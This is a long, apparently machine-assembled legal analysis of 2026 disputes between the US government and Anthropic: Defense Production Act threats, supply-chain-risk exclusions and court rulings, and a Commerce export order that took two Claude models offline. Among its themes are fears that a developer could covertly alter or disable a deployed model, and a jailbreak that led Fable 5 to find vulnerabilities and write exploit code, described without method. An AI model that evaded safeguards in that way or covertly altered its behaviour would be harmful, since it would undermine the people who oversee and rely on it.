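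An order to retrain Claude raises the new-product problem much more directly. Lee and colleagues point out that developers build safety into a model through training, which shapes how it reasons and what it will produce. Removing that training produces a different system whose behavior may be hard to predict. Anthropic's evidence that it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one, supports their point.

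Federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have claimed that the Act lets them force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had intended this, it should have said so clearly.

The government could reply that the training itself is the service it is ordering, because the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. It could also argue that Anthropic already did this kind of work. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company built Claude Gov using direct feedback from national security agencies and made it less prone to refuse their requests. A judge might see further adaptation as more of the same service. This argument is fairly strong for an order to reduce refusals in intelligence analysis, but much weaker for an order to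 prepare Claude to choose human targets, which Anthropic had never tried to do.

Even a valid order would depend on Anthropic's researchers, who could resign if they objected, since the Act exempts employment contracts.

The major questions doctrine would give a court another reason for caution. Rozenshtein expects it to matter more the further a demand moves from priority access. Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct industry, and the government would say that one supplier's contract is not a matter of vast economic significance. Anthropic would answer that if the president can order one developer to retrain its model, he can claim the same power over any model he considers useful for defense. Since only three justices relied on the doctrine in the 2026 tariff case, Anthropic would do better to argue first from the ordinary meaning of the text, which refers to accepting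 and performing contracts and does not mention redesigning a product.

Anthropic could also argue that an order to remove Claude's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would violate the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, such an order would compel Anthropic to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

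The government could reply that software it orders for its own use does not express the supplier's views, since nobody would mistake the output of a classified military system for Anthropic's opinion. This seems a good answer for a model that stays inside the military, but it would be a poor one if officials demanded changes to the public version of Claude. The free-speech claim that Anthropic later won concerned its public criticism of the Pentagon, so it did not settle whether training a model is speech.

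### The Apple comparison

The closest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's effort in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it open locked iPhones. In the best-known case, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a shooter's iPhone. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. Apple objected, arguing among other things that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help, and the government dropped the case before the courts resolved the question. In Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer".

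The FBI wanted Apple, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, to defeat safeguards that the company had built into its own product. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers and gives no authority to direct industry. The Defense Production Act expressly gives that authority, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger legal position. Anthropic was also a paid military supplier that had already adapted its product for the Pentagon, whereas Apple had no such role in the FBI's investigations.

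In other ways, the comparison understates the burden on Anthropic. The FBI wanted a tool to open a particular phone, while Hegseth wanted every new model within weeks of its release, so Anthropic might have had to repeat the retraining each time. Apple could also argue its case before it had to write anything, but an order under the Defense Production Act takes effect without a judge's approval, and the company that receives it has to go to court to stop it.

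### A security risk and an indispensable supplier

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the lawsuit, largely agreed. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the threat to use the Act as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

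The government has answered the objection only indirectly. Michael told the podcast that he was alarmed to discover how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic. On that reasoning, a supplier can be a risk because it is indispensable, and a military that depends on one company has good reason both to secure its supply and to look for others. Michael added in a March 2 memorandum that the risk had grown during the negotiations from a manageable business matter into an unacceptable threat, as Anthropic insisted on its terms and took the dispute to the press. That change could explain why the government would want to compel a supplier one month and exclude it the next, but not why Hegseth made both threats at the same meeting.

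An order to keep supplying Claude made sense if the Pentagon feared losing access to it, but not if it feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models. In that case, forcing the company to supply more of them would have increased the danger, and an order to retrain Claude would have relied on the suspected saboteur to make the changes. Anthropic's head of policy said that Hegseth never suggested at the February 24 meeting that the models were unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, and the government did not dispute this.

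## US procurement conditions and the exclusion of Anthropic

After dropping its threat to compel Anthropic in February 2026, the government relied on its power as a customer, which gives it influence over what a model's developer allows. Besides refusing to buy from Anthropic, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk under two similar laws, which affected its business with other contractors. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August 2026, and a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

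### Terms, eligibility and exclusion

A procurement contract can set what the government may do with a model, how soon it gets new versions and whether the developer must adapt them. Eligibility rules determine which developers can compete for the contract. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025, officials also approved Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified cloud work. Those checks concerned security, but Hegseth's January memorandum added a policy condition under which a developer that rejects "any lawful use" can no longer meet the Pentagon's standard terms for AI.

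Exclusion bars a supplier regardless of the terms it offers. The usual methods are suspension and debarment, which normally give a contractor a chance to respond before it loses work. The supply chain laws have a faster process. They also cover products that contractors build into their work for the government, so an excluded developer can lose customers that have no dispute with it.

### What an any-lawful-use clause changes

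A military intelligence office might buy Americans' location records from a data broker and use Claude to build profiles of individuals. If this amounted to mass surveillance, it would breach Anthropic's usage policy even if both steps were legal, and Anthropic could object or try to end the contract. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the work only has to be legal, and the government's own lawyers are the first to judge whether it is. The clause the Pentagon proposed to Anthropic would also have allowed contractors and subcontractors any lawful use.

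In either case, Anthropic might never find out, because it cannot see the military's prompts. The usage policy worked mainly by giving officials a reason to refuse such a project themselves, and an any-lawful-use clause removes that reason.

Even with the clause, the model can still refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A government that wants to be able to put a model to every lawful use therefore also needs the developer's help with training and filters.

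OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The wording OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes but limits use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would provide the model only through the cloud and run its own safety filters. Google reportedly accepted any lawful government purpose in a contract for classified work. That contract reportedly describes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no veto. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-use standard without similar public exceptions. The terms for Google and xAI are less certain because they come from press reports, not published contracts.

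OpenAI and Anthropic named the same two dangers, but Anthropic's policy prohibited the uses even where the law allowed them, while OpenAI's limits are tied to law and Pentagon policy and can loosen when the government changes either. OpenAI's filters may protect it more than its contract does, since a filter can block a request without involving a lawyer. In an internal memorandum published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's reported safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day the government cut off his own company.

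Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) defends the clause, arguing that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not settle whether the Pentagon may also label the company a security risk.

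### The two exclusion laws

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 added 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers more agencies and defines risk more broadly.

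| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, after a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
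| Reach into contractors' work | Technology bought for national security systems, but not equipment a contractor acquires incidentally | Covered technology that contractors supply to the agency or use in its contracts |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with no hearing for the company beforehand | To the company, with 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent, and to Congress |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

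Under § 3252, a contractor building a command system for the military could not include Claude in it, but could still use Claude to write its marketing material. Hegseth's February 27 public statement went much further and barred every company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Neither statute affects Anthropic's sales to the public. The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline relied on export law.

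Hegseth made the formal findings under both laws on March 3, four days after he announced the result. The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its developer adds new data. The Pentagon did not explain in the record which less intrusive measures it had considered.

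Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It had to petition in Washington because § 4713 gives an excluded company 60 days to seek review there (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and President Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other AI suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed, but the appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

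By the time Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, the government had given up much of its technical case. Anthropic had shown that it had no back door into deployed models, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Fortune (2026) reports that at a July 30 hearing, government lawyers instead argued that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. That concern applies to every developer, so the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it.

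Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment, because its loss of trust in Anthropic came mainly from the company's public criticism. Her evidence included Michael's complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the posts by Trump and Hegseth attacking the company's ideology. She also noted that the Pentagon had praised Claude and granted Anthropic security clearance while the same restrictions on surveillance and weapons were in force.

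The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin did not accept this, partly because the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, in which case accepting the terms would not have removed the risk. She also pointed to a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

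The government normally has more freedom to react to speech by its own contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this did not help the government, because its measures went beyond ending a contract and used its power over the public. She added that it would lose even under the test for contractors, which is more lenient toward the government.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on several other grounds:

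- The government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no hearing before harming its reputation and business, and showed no urgency that would excuse this.
- Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252, and the Pentagon conceded procedural errors that Lin found were not harmless.
- Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.
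- Most of the other agencies Anthropic sued had acted unlawfully in cutting it off on the president's order.

Gellis and Masnick (2026), in *Supply chain risk*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, report that the judge set aside the Pentagon's action and issued a permanent injunction. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit decision

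The D.C. Circuit case concerned only § 4713. On April 8 the court refused Anthropic's initial request to suspend the designation during the lawsuit, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In its *Order* (2026), the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchasing during a war, as the United States was then fighting Iran. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

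At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) of the legal news service MLex. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, in an opinion Katsas wrote for himself and Rao.

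The main dispute was over the word "manipulate" in § 4713. The majority gave it a neutral dictionary meaning, to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. This reading requires no bad motive. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, quotes Katsas's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer that trains a model not to do something the Pentagon wants could therefore count as a risk even if its intentions are good.

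Katsas answered Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a deployed model by writing that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". His point was that the military needs new versions of Claude, which Anthropic shapes through training. This is a reasonable point about how the military uses AI, since Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of release. But changes are easiest to catch in a new version, because the Pentagon and cloud providers test each one before approving it. The concern also applies to any developer that keeps updating its model.

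The majority accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any failure to give advance notice did no harm because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19 and considered the company's response, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his decision. The majority also held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after excluding it.

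Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the statute covers deliberate subversion through deception, not a contractor that openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. Because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not address the free-speech claim.

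Both readings have support in the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items do not require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any control over what a product does, it also covers most of the other items, and it is hard to see why Congress included the narrower words. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the legislative record points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority derived from dictionary definitions.

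### Why the two courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, whose definition is narrower because it refers to an adversary. The two rulings can therefore both be right on the law of exclusion. They conflict more directly over free speech, because both courts considered the same events.

Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found that the advocacy did not cause the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his account of the timeline. Anthropic had argued for AI safety limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use term.

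That timeline shows that advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It does not separate the effect of the refusal from that of the public criticism, because Amodei delivered both in the same statement on February 26. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because in it he blames both the contract terms and Anthropic's conduct in the press. It is therefore hard to conclude that speech played no part in the exclusion, although the Pentagon might still have excluded Anthropic for the refusal alone.

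The burden of proof may explain much of the disagreement between Lin and Katsas. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

### The criticism and the request for rehearing

The technology industry's main objection is that the D.C. Circuit has turned a law against hostile suppliers into a way to win contract disputes. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling treats openly stated license terms as a security threat. Software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products, so the ruling could affect many of them.

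The ruling still has limits, since officials must make written findings and the majority relied on facts that do not apply to every supplier, including the military's need for constant new versions. A company selling a product that never changes could argue that it cannot manipulate the product later. That argument is harder for AI developers to make. OpenAI's filters could fit the majority's definition more closely than Anthropic's usage policy does, because a filter can actually stop the model from answering.

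The limits also protect a company less if courts excuse violations. After September 25, a company that receives its notice late may have to show that an earlier chance to respond would have made a difference. It is unlikely to show this once the same official has read and rejected its objections.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

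The request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. Meanwhile, the § 4713 exclusion remains in force for Pentagon work, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal business and its unrelated dealings with defense contractors.

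### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on February 27, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

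In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, giving them until the start of September.

Many contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, or had used it to make them. Trade associations told Lin that their members had to reengineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, and had no clear guidance on work that Claude had helped to produce. These groups supported Anthropic and had reason to emphasize the burden. But the D.C. Circuit majority, which ruled against Anthropic, also accepted that checking each major contractor's uses of Claude would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

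The Pentagon seems to have missed its 180-day deadline for removing Claude. On September 25, more than three weeks after the deadline, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude from its systems. Lin's March injunction may have caused some of the delay, so the delay is not a reliable measure of how hard the model was to replace.

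The government also wanted Anthropic's next model. On April 7, five weeks after the exclusion, Anthropic announced it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

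## The June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's sales to the public, which the Pentagon's exclusion had not affected. It ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that night the company switched both off for every customer. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

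### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory letter

Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had settled on a voluntary approach to the most capable models. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Participating developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

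The section on this framework ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Developers could easily have read that as a promise not to require either. Legally, it only stops officials from citing that section as their authority, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute instead.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for what looks like help with a cyberattack.

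Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official told Axios that after the government learned of this, it tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

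Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, describes a copy of the letter. Lutnick required a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company disagreed with the order but complied. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

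### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's order allowed Americans and lawful permanent residents to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Under the order, an American in Paris could still use Fable, but a French student in Boston could not. A company can block a country fairly easily because an internet connection usually reveals the user's location, but it does not reveal citizenship, as the professional association ISACA points out.

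Many people also use a model through another company's product. If a US software firm builds Fable into a tool that automatically sends its 400 employees' requests to Anthropic, Anthropic sees one paying account. To comply, the firm would have to find out which employees are foreign nationals, block them, and convince Anthropic that it had done so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to also look for indirect routes, such as coding tools and autonomous agents that call the model in the background. Careful firms could make these checks in a few weeks, but the order took effect immediately.

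The 2018 statute allows fines of up to $1 million for a criminal violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, far more than the Defense Production Act does. Given the risk of a mistake, a full shutdown was the cautious choice. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so such orders give the industry a reason to start collecting identity documents.

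### The disputed jailbreak and the return of the models

Sacks, making the government's case publicly, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this account with Anthropic's.

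Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known. It later reported that, in the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If so, taking Fable offline deprived attackers of little. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those public models could check it. The company also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, had examined the original safeguards and found them extremely strong.

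These tests do not fully answer the government's concern. Fable runs on the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of them. An official who saw one bypass three days after release might reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts looked for more serious ones. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes this as the conservative course, in which the government stops the export first and settles the technical argument afterwards.

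The same reasoning applies to every capable model, since no developer can rule out jailbreaks. Yet the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which fed suspicions that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the opposite view from the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

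According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export controls more commonly deal with this kind of foreign access than with jailbreaks.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, still required a license and stayed offline longer. One likely reason is that Commerce could vet a list of institutions but not hundreds of millions of people.

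Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable returned the next day.

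The withdrawal followed promises from Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW, citing the June 30 letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic itself listed more commitments. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also report serious jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing. Fortune (2026) suggested that Anthropic had a commercial motive to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the risk of another shutdown could put investors off.

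### How export law applied to a service inside the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a permanent statute, so Commerce did not need an emergency declaration to use it. The Act covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements it through the Export Administration Regulations. When an export needs a license under these rules, it is usually because BIS has put the item on a control list and the destination is one of concern, or because the rules restrict the buyer or the intended use.

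Under the deemed-export rule, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as sending the designs to China. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The rule explains how a trade law could affect a foreign employee in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

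Commerce imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect without a published rule or a public comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, while the earlier ones concerned named buyers.

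He cited two provisions:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in listed countries such as China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

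### Whether a model is controlled "technology"

The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item. Blueprints for a jet engine fit easily, because a factory needs them to build the engine. A chatbot fits less well, and Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was necessary to develop, produce or use. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as possibly the first time Commerce has controlled a model itself instead of its weights or source code. The regulations do list "models" as a form technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

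Commerce had a choice of targets, and the legal difficulty changes with each.

| What Commerce might control | Whose access it would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The file of model weights | Foreign employees who can handle the file, and anyone abroad who might receive a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Lutnick named no outputs, and a general ban also stops harmless ones |
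| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

Weights are the easiest to defend as technology because they are the model itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights on the control list in January 2025. Trump's Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule, so it had no listed category for weights when it wanted one a year later. A control on weights would also have done little about the jailbreak, since it would have applied to Anthropic's staff and not Fable's customers. It might have locked out some of the researchers needed to improve the safeguards.

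Model outputs come closer to what officials feared. A separate Just Security article on outputs argued that a user in a restricted country does not need the weights if the model will write a missile's guidance code on request. Providing that code could be an export under the ordinary rules if it is information necessary to develop a controlled weapon. But on this theory, an answer about tax law or poetry is not an export. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is the factual question the two sides disagreed about.

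### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick's order applied to any use of the models by a foreigner, so most of its effect depended on treating use as a transfer. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

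A 2016 rule supports the same reading. In it, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. Someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer but never the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

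Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. On that view, access to a model gradually gives away part of the technology, and a rule that doesn't cover access leaves out a way the technology now leaks.

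Distillation is probably the best technical argument for treating access as release, but the regulations' treatment of object code seems to weaken it. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can sometimes recover much of the source code from the object code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make access to object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so Commerce could have addressed it by limiting heavy use.

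The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the question by amending the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, and Rozenshtein reads the House vote similarly. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power or remove doubt about it, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Commerce's own opinions count for more, because they show how the agency understood its rules before it had a reason to want a different answer. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that a model was a controlled item.

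Anthropic also had a possible defense in § 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. That defense would have been awkward to combine with the argument above that access is not a release. To call Fable published, Anthropic would have had to say that selling access to the model had put the model itself in the public's hands.

### A worldwide ban based on a short list of countries

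The two provisions Lutnick cited raise problems even if a model counts as technology and access to it counts as an export. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that models with strong hacking abilities pose a real risk of helping such users, but finds no precedent for using that risk to require licenses for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, complained that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britain from using American models.

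The government could argue that the nature of the product required a broad order. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from London under a British colleague's name, and a company that cannot check nationality can block that officer only by blocking everyone who might be one. The regulation refers to diversion as well as direct sales, and Lutnick's June 30 statement on "diversion risks" suggests that this was Commerce's reasoning. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service with a military use. A court would probably also expect some explanation of why lesser measures, such as blocking suspicious accounts, would fail, and Lutnick gave none.

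The interim-control provision fits the order's scope better because it does not depend on a list of countries, but it has a procedural weakness. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said § 4817(b)(2) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

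Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have acted more publicly by having BIS publish technical thresholds for every developer under 0Y521, a temporary holding category in the control list. Other companies would then have known whether their models were covered, but this would have taken longer and shown attackers which abilities the government feared.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The published text made that authority harder to defend because it tied a worldwide ban to a rule about particular countries. The order looks easiest to defend as a limit on foreign employees who handle the weights, and hardest to defend as a ban on ordinary customers who only send prompts, who were the people most affected.

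### The customer lawsuit

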